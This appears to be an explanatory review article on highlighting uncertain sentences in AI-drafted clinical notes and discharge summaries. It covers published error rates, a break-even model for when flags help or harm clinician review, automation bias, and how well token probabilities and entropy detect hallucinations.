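# Uncertainty highlighting for clinician review of AI-generated summaries

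## What clinicians review and what a flag is meant to do

Uncertainty highlighting marks the parts of a machine-written text that are most likely to be wrong. In medicine, these texts are the discharge summary that goes to the family doctor when a patient leaves hospital, the note of a clinic visit, and the chart summary that condenses years of records before an appointment. Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, now draft all of these. For visit notes, the usual tool is an ambient scribe, software that records the conversation between doctor and patient and turns it into a note. A clinician checks, corrects and signs the draft, and other clinicians then rely on it as part of the record.

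### The cost of checking

Much of the safety of this arrangement depends on the clinician's sign-off. In *Regulating the drafting fiction*, Atiku (2026) reviewed 74 official documents relevant to AI scribes and found that they repeatedly treat AI text as provisional until a clinician has reviewed it. The documents mostly don't specify how thorough that review must be or when the clinician should find time for it.

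The difficulty with checking a summary exhaustively is the time it takes. Writing a discharge summary by hand takes 15 to 30 minutes, according to Stanford (2026). In a study by UMass Amherst and the company Mendel, reported by Clinical Trials Arena, a trained clinician needed 92 minutes on average to label a single AI-generated summary. Research labelling is slower than anything a ward doctor would do, but the figure gives some idea of how long an exhaustive check takes.

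Smaller checks also reduce the gain. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), three physicians reviewed 24 AI-drafted reports. They changed about 8% of the text and found no safety-critical problem, but they rated the effort as roughly equal to writing the reports themselves because they felt they had to verify everything. This rating reflects the perceptions of only three people. In *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, a larger study of healthcare professionals, users of generative AI estimated that they saved 26 minutes a day, but their documentation burden did not differ significantly from that of non-users. In a ten-week Stanford pilot that TechTarget describes, 11 hospital physicians received AI drafts of the hospital course every night and saved only a modest amount of time.

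General practitioners give a more positive account. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, Blease, Kharko and colleagues (2026) surveyed 141 scribe users in Britain, 80% of whom reported spending less time on documentation. Part of the difference may come from the source record, meaning the notes, results, transcript or other material the model summarizes. A GP checking a visit note has just heard the whole conversation, whereas a hospital doctor signing off a summary of a two-week stay has to reopen notes that colleagues wrote.

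Flags are meant to save clinicians some of the work of checking a summary. A flag marks a statement as possibly wrong, and a highlight is a flag shown as colour or underlining in the text. If the errors are in a few sentences and software can identify them, the clinician can spend the checking time on those sentences.

### How often the drafts are wrong

Here, a hallucination is a statement in the summary that the source record does not support, and an omission is important content of the source record that is missing from the summary. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) describe a chest-pain consultation in which the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible and the scribe's note recorded an aspirin allergy. This hallucination could lead a later doctor to withhold aspirin during a heart attack. *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation* describes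 an omission in a well-written AI discharge summary sent to a rehabilitation clinician, which listed an anticonvulsant without explaining the dose or saying whether the patient had ever had a seizure.

Published rates for such errors run from about 1% to nearly 100%, so the designs matter.

In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) generated 450 notes from mock primary-care consultations, using 18 variants of prompt and workflow, and recruited 50 doctors to check them. Two doctors judged each sentence and a senior clinician settled disagreements. Of 12,999 note sentences, 191 (1.47%) had no support in the transcript, and 84 of those were classed as major because they could have changed the patient's diagnosis or management. The doctors also found that 1,712 of 49,590 transcript sentences (3.45%) held relevant content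 that the note had left out. Because the two percentages have different denominators, they understate how much more common omissions were. Each note had about 3.8 omitted sentences and 0.4 hallucinated ones, a ninefold difference. Results also varied widely between variants, with one producing 25 major hallucinations in its 25 notes and another producing only one.

In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) report on 31 volunteer physicians at UC Davis who used an AI scribe for two months and rated 356 of its 7,545 drafts. The physicians reported an omission in 18% of the rated notes, a hallucination in 11.5%, and an error that risked serious harm if left uncorrected in 5.3%. They rated notes from their own visits, typically about four hours afterwards, so the ratings depended partly on memory. They counted only invented content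 as hallucination and recorded misattributed remarks separately, in 9.3% of notes. Some of those remarks would be hallucinations under the broader definition above.

Fox and colleagues ran 142 consultations, none with a real patient, through three commercial scribes and audited the resulting 565 notes. AI models first proposed candidate errors. Two other models, told to reject any candidate they defensibly could, then cut 5,898 candidates to 618, with a third model breaking ties. At least one surviving error appeared in 31.3% of the notes. Omissions made up 23.1% of the surviving errors and occurred in 15.4% of notes, close to the UC Davis figure.

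Much of the gap between 1.47% and 31.3% arises because the first figure counts sentences and the second counts notes. The notes that Asgari and colleagues studied averaged 29 sentences. If 1.47% of sentences are wrong and the errors are randomly distributed, about 35% of notes will contain at least one. The share would be lower if errors clustered in a few notes. Error rates also depend on the task. A scribe condenses one conversation, whereas a chart summary draws on many older documents, and in *Artificial Intelligence-Generated Electronic Medical Record Summarization in Breast Surgical Oncology* clinicians had to correct errors in 40% of cases. Test conditions can add errors too. The scribes in the 2026 audit had no access to patient records, and the rate falls to 24.8% when invented identities and dates, which a record might have prevented, are excluded.

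How strictly errors are labelled may matter most. Fox and colleagues had the same model rejudge 1,295 of their candidate errors on the same evidence, this time asking whether a reasonable reviewer would want the point corrected before sign-off. The share of candidates upheld rose from 9.3% to 79.0%, and the share of notes with at least one error rose from 27.8% to 96.5%. Clinicians seem to lean towards a more lenient standard for what counts as an error. When two clinicians checked samples of the findings, they also judged all 13 of the rejected candidates that the researchers had mixed in to be genuine.

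Reasonable inferences can be hard to distinguish from hallucinations. *The Science of Confabulation Elimination*, from the scribe company Abridge, describes a doctor and patient discussing continuing metformin and monitoring HbA1c, a blood-sugar measure. The note mentions diabetes, although neither of them said the word. Abridge treats this as a reasonable inference, but a stricter labeller could call it a hallucination. That choice determines whether a flag on the sentence counts as correct or as a false alarm, so any accuracy figure for flags depends on the labelling standard.

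### A flagged summary

Here is an invented discharge summary of six sentences. Bold type stands in for the highlight.

> Woman of 82 with atrial fibrillation, admitted on 3 March with pneumonia. Received intravenous co-amoxiclav for three days, then oral amoxicillin. **Kidney function back to baseline at discharge.** Continues apixaban 5 mg twice daily. **Allergic to codeine (rash).** GP review in two weeks.

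The physician starts with the kidney sentence and opens the blood results. Creatinine, which rises when the kidneys work badly, was 150 on the morning of discharge, compared with a usual value of 85. The sentence is wrong, and she rewrites it. She then checks the codeine sentence against the admission note, where a nurse recorded the rash. That sentence is right, so the flag was a false alarm, and checking it took her perhaps half a minute.

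The summary has two unflagged problems. On the second day, a pharmacist halved the dose of apixaban, a blood thinner, because of the patient's age and kidney function, but the summary still gives the old dose. The summary also omits the radiologist's request for a repeat chest X-ray in six weeks.

The standard measures of a flagging system can be read off this example:

- *Flag sensitivity* is the share of all errors that carry a flag. Here it is one in three, or one in two if only wrong statements count and the missing X-ray does not.
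- *Flag precision* is the share of flags that mark a real error, here one in two.
- *Flag density* is the share of the document that is flagged, here two sentences of six.

The colours depend on a score for each sentence and a *threshold*, the score at which a statement is flagged. Software can compute the scores in several ways, which later sections test. Whoever sets the threshold trades these quantities against each other. A setting that flags more readily might have caught the apixaban dose, but it would probably also have coloured the antibiotics and the GP appointment, which are correct. Density would therefore rise, and precision would usually fall.

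No threshold would have caught the omitted X-ray, because the summary has no sentence about it to colour. Software can in principle list missing facts beside the text, but finding them is harder than checking what is written. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested eight designs of AI checker on pairs of notes, one sound and one with a single planted flaw, and measured how well each design scored the flawed note lower. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, the designs reached 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered statements and 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions. Having the checker first list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note closed part of the gap.

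### Two policies for the unmarked text

After the physician has dealt with both flags, how she handles the remaining four sentences depends on which of two policies she is following. Discussions of highlighting often don't distinguish between these policies.

Under a *full read with flags*, she checks every sentence against the record, as she would without flags, and looks harder at the highlighted ones. She has a fair chance of finding the apixaban error, and may also find the missing X-ray if she reads the record itself rather than only looking up what the summary mentions. The policy depends on her reading unmarked text as carefully as she did before the flags were added. If she does, even a flagging system with poor sensitivity can help her catch some additional errors, but she will spend time on false alarms, and there is little reason to expect the policy to save time overall.

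Under *flags-only review*, she checks the two highlighted sentences, skims or skips the rest, and signs, so the wrong apixaban dose goes to the GP. The time saving comes from not reading the whole draft closely, which is roughly what Zhang and colleagues have in mind when they call for "confidence-based selective verification". The policy assumes that flags catch about as much as a full read would, or that the errors they miss are rare or harmless enough to accept. Flags don't have to catch every error, since clinicians reading a whole draft miss some too. The policy also assumes that somebody will take responsibility for text that no human has checked, which the physicians in that pilot were unwilling to do.

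A hospital can require clinicians to read the whole summary, but they may still check only the flagged sentences. The cause would be automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output, or the absence of a warning, without adequate checking. With highlights, the absence of a warning is the greater worry, because a plain sentence among coloured ones can look as if it has already been checked. Ordinary usage data do not show how often this happens. At UC Davis, Taylor and colleagues found that physicians had left 143 of 960 AI notes entirely unedited, but a physician may have read such a note closely and found nothing to change.

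### What hospital products show reviewers today

Microsoft's Dragon Copilot, a documentation assistant that includes an ambient scribe, displays its sections on a blue background with a blue dot beside the heading. According to Microsoft's *The review workflow*, this marking shows that AI generated the section and disappears once the clinician edits it. The marking does not distinguish a doubtful dose from a certain one, and correcting one word is enough to remove it. Microsoft's *Transparency whitepaper* requires clinicians to review all generated content and names automation bias as a concern. It also advises hospitals to provide one-click access to the source transcript. According to Nuance's *Dragon Copilot FAQs (nurse managers)*, transcripts are available to nurses for 48 hours after the recording.

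Abridge uses a model to detect unsupported claims. Before the clinician sees the draft, a second system corrects each detected claim, deletes it or dismisses the flag. The company reports that its detector catches 97% of the unsupported claims in an internal benchmark. The clinician receives the revised draft and a feature called Linked Evidence, which shows the evidence for each AI-generated summary.

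Tortus, a British scribe company, has built a similar system and is sceptical of flags. "Flagging errors for busy clinicians to manually fix adds friction," it argues in *Hardening The Shell*. The company ran its correction software in the background of live consultations, without changing the notes clinicians received. According to its own detector, the corrections would have raised the share of notes free of hallucinations from 34% to 86%.

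These documents describe marks of origin, links to evidence and silent correction. None describes a highlight for statements that the software rates as doubtful, though other products may have one. After silent correction removes most of the statements that a detector classifies as unsupported, many of the remaining errors will be ones the detector missed. Highlights based on the same scores and threshold would leave those errors unmarked.

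## How to calculate whether flags help or harm

A flagging system that misses errors can still help, provided that clinicians go on finding enough of the errors it misses. How many they need to find depends on four rates:

- s is flag sensitivity.
- d_f is the share of flagged errors that the reviewer finds.
- d_u is the share of unflagged errors that the reviewer finds.
- d_0 is the share of errors that the reviewer finds when the summary has no flags at all.

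With flags, the reviewer finds s·d_f of all errors in the flagged text and (1 − s)·d_u in the rest. Flags therefore help when

s·d_f + (1 − s)·d_u > d_0

Subtracting s·d_f from both sides and dividing by (1 − s) gives the break-even value of d_u. If the reviewer's detection rate in unflagged text drops below it, flags do harm:

d_u = (d_0 − s·d_f) / (1 − s)

Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, split the problem in the same way for software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms, the X-rays used in breast screening. Their equation counts missed cancers instead of found ones. They had first considered a simpler model in which a cancer goes undetected only if both the software and the radiologist miss it, so adding marks can never make detection worse. They replaced it partly because nobody could be sure that radiologists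 search as well with the software as without it. d_u and d_0 have to be separate rates here for the same reason.

### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers. A batch of 1,000 summary sentences contains 50 that are wrong. Without flags, reviewers find 25 of these errors, so d_0 is 50%. They find 90% of the errors that are flagged. Fractions of an error are averages over many such batches.

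If flag sensitivity is 70%, the flags mark 35 errors and reviewers find 31.5 of them. Even if reviewers never looked at the unflagged text, they would find more errors than the 25 they found before.

If sensitivity is 40%, the flags mark 20 of the 50 errors, and reviewers find 18 of those. The total then depends on how many of the 30 unflagged errors they find. At the old detection rate of 50%, they find 15, for a total of 33. If the rate falls to 10%, they find only three, and the total of 21 is lower than the 25 they would find without flags. To break even, they need to find seven of the 30, or about 23%.

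| Flag sensitivity | Found if d_u stays at 50% | Found if d_u falls to 10% | Found if d_u falls to 0% | Break-even d_u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 39 | 33 | 31.5 | none: flags help even at 0% |
| 40% | 33 | 21 | 18 | 23% |
| 20% | 29 | 13 | 9 | 40% |

If reviewers read only the flagged text, d_u is close to zero, so they find more errors than they would in an unaided full read only if s·d_f is greater than d_0. In this example, that requires a sensitivity above 56%. If hurried reviewers found only 30% of errors without flags, the required sensitivity would fall to just above 33%.

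Highlights can't mark omissions, which makes it much harder for flags to help overall. Omissions outnumbered hallucinations about nine to one in the notes that Asgari and colleagues studied, so a scorer that flagged every hallucination would have a sensitivity of only about 10% across all errors. With the other rates unchanged, break-even is then about 46%, so flags would do harm if detection of unflagged errors fell by five percentage points.

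### Which errors carry the flags

The total of 33 in the example assumes that unflagged errors are as easy to find as flagged ones. Suppose instead that the scorer mostly catches obvious errors. Without flags, reviewers would have found 80% of the 20 errors it catches and 30% of the 30 it misses, which is still 25 in total. With flags, they find 18 of the first group and nine of the second, or 27 in total. The gain falls from eight errors to two even though reviewers check unflagged text as carefully as before, and d_u starts only seven points above break-even.

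The result is much better in the reverse case, where reviewers alone would have found 20% of the errors that the scorer catches and 70% of the others. Flags then raise the total found from 25 to 39. Strigini and colleagues express the overlap between human and machine failures as a covariance. They point out that software could be very useful if it were good at detecting the cancers radiologists tend to miss, even if it did much worse on most others. Two scorers with the same sensitivity can therefore differ greatly in how many more errors they help a reviewer find.

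A plain count of errors also gives a wrong appointment date the same weight as a wrong dose of a blood thinner. If 45 of the 50 errors are trivial and five are serious, and the scorer flags 35 trivial errors and no serious ones, its sensitivity is still 70%. Without flags, reviewers find half of each kind and miss 22.5 trivial errors and 2.5 serious ones. With flags, if d_u falls to 10%, they miss 12.5 trivial errors and 4.5 serious ones.

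With flags, reviewers find 33 errors instead of 25, but this includes ten additional trivial errors and two fewer serious ones. If one serious error does more harm than five trivial ones, the flags have made the summaries more dangerous. A dose that could cause a major bleed seems far more harmful than five trivial errors.

The formula can take this into account if s is the share of total *harm* that carries a flag. If one serious error counts as much as 20 trivial ones, the scorer's sensitivity drops from 70% to 24%. There was no break-even point at 70%, but now there is one at 37%. This version assumes that reviewers find serious and trivial errors equally often in flagged text, and also equally often in unflagged text. If they don't, each kind of error needs its own detection rates.

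### False alarms and ignored flags

Flags on correct sentences don't appear in the formula, but they can lower d_f. If the scorer with 70% sensitivity also flags 10% of the 950 correct sentences, reviewers see 35 true flags and 95 false ones, a precision of 27%. If the drafts then improve until only 15 sentences in 1,000 are wrong, close to the hallucination rate that Asgari and colleagues reported, the same scorer at the same threshold produces about 10 true flags and 99 false ones. Precision falls to just under 10% because there are fewer errors to catch.

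A stricter threshold improves precision. If it flags only 40% of errors and 2% of correct sentences, the original batch, which contains 50 errors, yields 20 true flags and 19 false ones, so about half of the flags are right. But this threshold leaves 60% of errors unflagged, so flagging can do harm if clinicians neglect the unflagged text.

How much low precision matters depends on what reviewers do with doubtful flags. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, had 56 students run a simulated chemical plant. The students decided which containers of product to send back for rework while doing mental arithmetic. In every group the alarm sounded for 80% of faulty containers and 40% of good ones. The researchers varied only how common faults were, so precision ranged from 10% to 90% across groups. By the second block of trials,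 students acted on almost all alarms when precision was 70% or 90%, but on about 16% when it was 10%.

Ignoring most alarms was sensible for the 10% group, who lost points for each wrong decision and couldn't check whether an alarm was true. Clinicians, however, can check a flag by opening the record. In three further experiments, Manzey and colleagues let participants check alarms against other data, and participants ignored far fewer of them. Making the check more laborious didn't undo this improvement, but giving participants a second task to do at the same time did affect it. The second task may be the more relevant condition for a doctor signing summaries between patients.

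In the worked example, suppose reviewers act on only half of the flags and read the other flagged sentences only as carefully as they would without a flag. They find 90% of the errors in the sentences where they act on the flag and 50% in the others, so d_f falls to 70%. At a flag sensitivity of 70%, they now find 24.5 flagged errors instead of 31.5, slightly fewer than the 25 errors they found with no flags. At this sensitivity, reviewers who skip the unflagged text therefore find as many errors as they would with no flags only if they act on enough of the flags.

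Reviewers can also add errors by believing false flags, and the formula doesn't count these. If the physician in the earlier example had deleted the codeine allergy because it was highlighted, she would have added an error to a correct summary. If reviewers wrongly changed one in ten of the 95 falsely flagged sentences, they would add 9.5 errors, more than the 6.5 extra errors that flags-only review catches at 70% sensitivity.

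More conspicuous highlights may increase this risk. Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2023), in *Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*, asked 56 people wearing augmented-reality headsets to find a target among 48 objects in a room. Some had an arrow pointing to the target, some a small map and some a picture of it, and for one group the cue was wrong on 17% of trials. The arrow and the map helped more than the picture, but people also more often followed the most effective cue blindly when it was wrong. Checking a drug allergy against an admission note takes more deliberate thought than spotting an object, so the result may apply only weakly to reviewing summaries.

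### Why reviewers might miss more in unflagged text

One reason d_u may fall is that reviewers take a missing flag to mean the sentence is correct. At 70% sensitivity and 27% precision, the 870 unflagged sentences contain 15 errors, so the chance that any one of them is wrong drops from 5% to 1.7%. Reviewers can reasonably check these sentences somewhat less carefully. But they may relax more than the flags justify, because they can't tell from the page how many errors the scorer missed. At the stricter threshold, 3.1% of the unflagged sentences are wrong, although they look the same to reviewers as those at the other threshold.

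Meyer's *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* distinguishes compliance, which is acting on a warning, from reliance, which is not acting when there is none. Compliance mostly affects d_f and reliance mostly affects d_u. In the chemical plant experiment, students let through practically all the containers without an alarm, as long as more than 80% of those containers were good. They couldn't inspect the containers themselves, so the experiment shows how readily people rely on the absence of an alarm, but not whether they would stop checking if they were able to check.

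The other reason is that a highlight draws the eye, whatever the reader believes about the rest of the text. *Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues* (Yeh, Wickens and Seagull, 1998) reports an experiment in which 16 soldiers and civilians searched virtual terrain for military targets. An arrow pointed to every tank but never to a soldier. On one trial in ten, a nuclear device also lay near the tank or soldier, and participants knew that reporting it took priority over everything else. They found the device 72% of the time when it was near an uncued soldier, but only 53% when it was near a cued tank.

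This pattern would be harmful in a discharge summary, where a flag on a trivial detail might distract the reader from a dangerous dose two lines down. But the experiment's design probably exaggerates the effect, because each trial ended as soon as the participant reported one target. Anyone who followed the arrow to the tank lost the chance to find the device, whereas a clinician who has dealt with a flag can keep reading. Tanks and soldiers also look different, which may account for part of the gap.

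Even taken at face value, a drop of this size wouldn't always make flags harmful. The same proportional drop would take d_u in the worked example from 50% to about 37%. At 40% sensitivity, reviewers would then find 29 errors, which is still more than 25. At 20% sensitivity, they would find fewer than 24.

Better flags may also lead reviewers to neglect unflagged text more. In *Display signaling in augmented reality* (2001), 16 military personnel piloted an unmanned aircraft and searched for camouflaged targets, with cues that were either always right or right 75% of the time. Cues helped them find the targets they expected but drew their attention away from unexpected ones. Both effects were smaller with the less reliable cues. If reviewers of summaries behave the same way, a developer who improves the scorer can't assume that d_u will stay the same. In the table above, moving up to a better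 row may also mean moving across it, from 50% towards zero.

Telling clinicians to read everything may not prevent this. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of experiments on automated aids, concludes that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias, and that it affects experts as much as novices. It also finds that people monitor automation less well when other tasks compete for their attention. The review predates language models, and none of this work measured how carefully doctors read an unhighlighted sentence between two highlighted ones.

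### Measuring the four rates

We can calculate that a d_u of 10% would be dangerous at 40% sensitivity, but not whether physicians' actual d_u is 10% or 45%. Researchers can measure the scorer's sensitivity, s, without reviewers by running the scorer on summaries whose errors they already know. To measure the other three rates, they need people to review the same drafts with and without flags, and they have to count flagged and unflagged errors separately. A study that reports only the total number of errors found could hide a large gain on flagged errors and a large loss on the rest. Researchers need to split the unaided group's results the same way, because the errors that a scorer misses may be harder to find even without flags.

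Strigini and colleagues note that a trial of mammogram software included a much higher proportion of cancers than the screened population, where the rate is below 1%, to keep the trial reasonably short. They warn that this may change how radiologists perform. Studies that plant errors in summaries have the same problem. A reviewer who finds an error in every document has much more reason to keep reading the unmarked text closely than a doctor whose last 20 summaries were fine.

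## Token probabilities tested as error detectors

The break-even calculation takes flag sensitivity as given, but sensitivity depends on the score used to decide what to flag. The score that needs the least extra computation is the probability that a language model already calculates for each word as it writes the summary.

### How a model assigns a probability

A language model writes a summary one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, it uses the source record, its instructions and the summary so far to compute a score for every entry in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The software then picks a token, often the most probable one.

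The *token probability* is the probability of the token that the software picked. Researchers usually take its logarithm, because the probabilities of successive tokens multiply and logarithms simply add up:

log-probability of token i = log p(tᵢ | source record, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

A probability of 0.98 has a natural logarithm of −0.02, and 0.40 has one of −0.92.

*Token entropy* takes in the alternatives as well. It adds up over every entry v in the vocabulary:

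H = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability, and it rises as the probability spreads out. If a model gives one dose a probability of 0.98 and another 0.02, the entropy is about 0.1. If it gives three doses probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, the entropy is about 1.1.

Entropy is calculated from the model's full probability distribution (*Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models*, 2026), so a service that returns only the log-probability of the chosen token isn't enough. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2025) had to leave out Claude and Gemini because neither offered log-probabilities when testing began in May 2024. *Conformal Prediction for Risk-Controlled Medical Entity Extraction Across Clinical Domains* (Shrestha and Kim,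 2026) used log-probabilities from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. A hospital that runs an open-weight model can compute both scores itself, but one that buys a finished scribe depends on what the vendor provides.

Xiao, Soni and Wang (2026), in *Reverse Probing*, work around missing access to a model's token probabilities by feeding its finished summary to an open model and recording the probability that model would have given each token. This works for any text, including text written by a doctor. But the score measures how predictable the text is to the open model, which may differ from how uncertain the original model was when writing it.

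### From tokens to a flagged sentence

A clinician needs a mark on a phrase or a sentence, so the software has to pool the token scores into one number and compare that with a threshold. *HD-NDEs* (2025) gives the usual options, which are the average or the worst value in the sentence, for either log-probability or entropy. Averaging log-probabilities and converting back gives the geometric mean:

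score = exp( (1/n) Σ log pᵢ )

Suppose a sentence about a drug has eleven tokens with probability 0.98 and a dose token with probability 0.40. The geometric mean is about 0.91, so a system that flags sentences with a mean below 0.80 would not flag it. Applying the same threshold to the minimum probability, 0.40, would flag it.

*Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (Ren, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) includes a wrong diagnosis of anticholinergic toxicity in which averaging token probabilities hid the model's uncertainty. The model split the name into five tokens and had very low confidence in the first, "Ant". The remaining tokens were easy to predict from it, which raised the average to 0.754. Long drug and disease names are common in medicine, so averaging will often hide low confidence in the one token that determines which name the model writes.

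Using the minimum token probability has the opposite weakness, because it will flag long sentences largely for being long. If harmless word choices leave 2% of tokens below 0.40, and these are scattered at random, about 22% of twelve-token sentences and about 55% of forty-token sentences will contain at least one.

Scoring only the clinically important tokens partly avoids both problems. Shrestha and Kim take the geometric mean of the token probabilities within each extracted term, such as a drug or a body part, so fluent text around the term can't raise its score. But the software must identify which tokens matter. In the patient summaries that Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues (2024) labelled for *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries*, many errors didn't correspond to medical terms. One model called a patient's pneumonia "mild" without support, and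 a method that scored only the word "pneumonia" would have missed the error.

### Improbable wording and unsupported facts

Pooling can't fix a more basic problem, which is that token probabilities don't separate uncertainty about facts from uncertainty about wording. Suppose a model is about to write that a patient was "discharged", with a probability of 0.40, but could also write "released" (0.35) or "sent" (0.25). These probabilities are the same as for the doses above, so the entropy is the same too, but only the dose should be flagged. *ReXTrust* (Hardy, Kim and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point about radiology reports, where high uncertainty may only mean that several continuations were viable.

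Errors can also have high probabilities, because a stock phrase is highly probable whether or not it is true of this patient. Both the source record and common medical phrasing influence the probabilities, and a single number can't separate the two. *On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making* describes a diagnostic system that uses the geometric mean of token probabilities as one of several scores, since on its own it may reflect "local fluency".

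### Reading an offline test

In an offline test, researchers run the scorer on text with labelled errors and check whether the errors get more suspicious scores than the correct items. They usually report the *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen error gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen correct item. A value of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

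The scorer in the earlier worked example flagged 70% of the errors and 10% of the correct sentences. If the scores of correct and wrong sentences follow bell curves of equal width, this performance requires an AUROC of about 0.90, and a scorer with an AUROC of 0.74 would have to flag about 35% of the correct sentences to catch the same share of errors. In the batch of 1,000 sentences with 50 errors, it would flag 35 errors and about 330 correct sentences, so precision would fall from 27% to under 10%.

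AUROC does not depend on how rare errors are, so it can be high even when nearly all of a system's flags are false. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore also reports the AUPRC, the area under the curve of precision against sensitivity. Random guessing gives an AUPRC about equal to the share of tokens that are errors, so if 7% of tokens are errors, an AUPRC of 0.07 is no better than chance.

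Both measures describe how well a score ranks errors. Setting a threshold makes it possible to calculate s and flag precision from the same data, but d_f and d_u have to be measured in experiments with people. A later section describes one such experiment, in which programmers were shown low-probability tokens.

### Results on medical text

The results vary a great deal with the kind of text.

| Test | Text scored | Source of the error labels | Score | AUROC |
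|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bentegeac and colleagues | One-letter answers to US medical exam questions | Answer key | Token probability | 0.71 to 0.87 |
| Ren and colleagues | Diagnoses, on two datasets | Reference diagnoses | Entropy | 0.50 and 0.77 |
| Hardy and colleagues | Findings in chest X-ray reports | GPT-4o, comparing with the radiologist's report | Entropy | 0.74 |
| Xiao and colleagues | Discharge summaries for patients | Two medical students | Entropy, from a model re-reading the text | 0.43 to 0.54 |

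The exam questions are the most favourable case because each answer is a single letter, so its probability mostly reflects the choice between answers rather than the choice of wording. Bentegeac and colleagues put 2,522 of these questions to nine models and recorded the probability of the letter each model chose. Even here, the useful threshold was extremely high. For GPT-4o it rounded to 100%, with 98% of answers correct above it and 66% below, so an answer may fall in the less accurate group even when its probability looks high to a clinician.

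Radiology reports are closer to the task. Hardy and colleagues tested whether the entropy of MedVersa's predictions could detect hallucinations in the reports it writes from chest X-rays. GPT-4o labeled a finding a hallucination unless the radiologist's report fully supported it, so a true finding that the radiologist hadn't mentioned would count as an error. A detector trained on MedVersa's internal activations reached 0.88 on the same findings, so the activations contained a good deal of information that entropy didn't capture.

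In *Semantic Consistency-Based Uncertainty Quantification for Factuality in Radiology Report Generation*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) scored the uncertainty of whole reports written by another model, RaDialog. Two versions of sequence entropy, which is based on the probability of the full text, correlated with an automatic measure of factual accuracy at −0.33 and −0.36. Reports with higher entropy tended to be less accurate, as expected, but entropy accounted for only 11% to 13% of the variation in accuracy. A radiologist also can't use a whole-report score to identify which sentence to check.

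Xiao and colleagues ran the test whose text is closest to the summaries that a ward doctor signs. They used 200 patient summaries labelled by Hegselmann and colleagues, 100 written by doctors and 100 by AI models. Two sixth-year German medical students had compared each summary with the hospital-course section of the patient's notes, marking 286 unsupported passages in the doctors' summaries and 114 in the AI ones. On the AI summaries, where about 2% of tokens were unsupported, token entropy had an AUPRC of about 0.04. On the doctors' summaries, it was no better than random guessing.

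An AUROC below 0.5 means that the unsupported tokens were, on average, slightly *more* predictable than the supported ones. The kind of error may explain this. In one example from Hegselmann and colleagues, a model wrongly told a patient to continue antibiotics at home. They note that such advice is reasonable and common in patient summaries, which also makes it easy to predict.

These figures probably understate what token probabilities can do, because none of the models Xiao and colleagues used had written the summaries. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.55 for entropy and attributes this to using TinyLlama, a small model, instead of the model that wrote the text. MedVersa scored its own reports and did better, which fits that explanation. But the two clinical tests also differ in source material, labels and the unit they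 score, so comparing them can't show how much the choice of model matters.

The labels also limit these tests. When the two students worked independently, they agreed on only 59% of the passages marked in the AI summaries. Many of the statements labeled as hallucinations in the doctors' summaries may be true, because a doctor can draw on facts that the hospital-course section leaves out. Versions of Llama 2, a model from 2023, produced 83 of the 114 errors in the AI summaries, so the dataset provides little evidence about the errors of current models. None of these tests used notes from an AI scribe.

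Looking at neighbouring tokens improves error detection somewhat. Errors usually run over several tokens, and *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion* reports that knowing whether one token is hallucinated removes 76% of the uncertainty about the next. When Xiao and colleagues used entropy over a sliding window of nine tokens, the AUROC rose to between 0.51 and 0.69.

### Calibration

A score can rank errors well and still be misleading as a percentage. It is well calibrated if, among statements scored at 0.9, about 90% are correct. Shrestha and Kim found that when GPT-4.1 extracted terms from US drug labels, its probabilities were mostly too low, with an average gap of 0.018 between confidence and accuracy. On chest X-ray reports, they were too high, and the gap was 0.147. A threshold chosen for one type of document may therefore be badly wrong for another, even with the same model.

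Developers can correct such gaps if they have labelled examples. In *Unknown is not normal* (2026), models identified whether findings were present or absent, for use in clinical risk scores. The token probabilities of Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, had an average gap of 0.048. Fitting a correction curve on 30% of the data reduced the gap to 0.002 on the rest.

But this kind of correction can make two scores equal but can't reverse their order, so it does little for a score with a poor AUROC. If a wrong dose scores 0.97 and a correct one 0.95, the corrected scores might be 0.80 and 0.75, and the wrong dose would still look safer.

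### Comparing predictions with and without the record

Improving the ranking takes information about the record itself. Xiao and colleagues get this by running the open model over each summary twice, once with the hospital course in front of it and once without. For each token they compute, among other things:

log p(with the record) − log p(without the record)

If a dose has a probability of 0.40 with the record and 0.05 without it, the difference in log probability is about 2.1, which suggests that the dose came from the record. A stock phrase might have a probability of 0.95 both times, for a difference of zero. The paper describes tokens that the surrounding text alone can explain as "fluent, but not grounded". A difference of zero doesn't prove an error, since many true sentences are predictable, so the researchers trained a classifier on up to 454 such features for the smaller models.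 The most consistent predictor was a measure of how far the record shifted the model's predictions.

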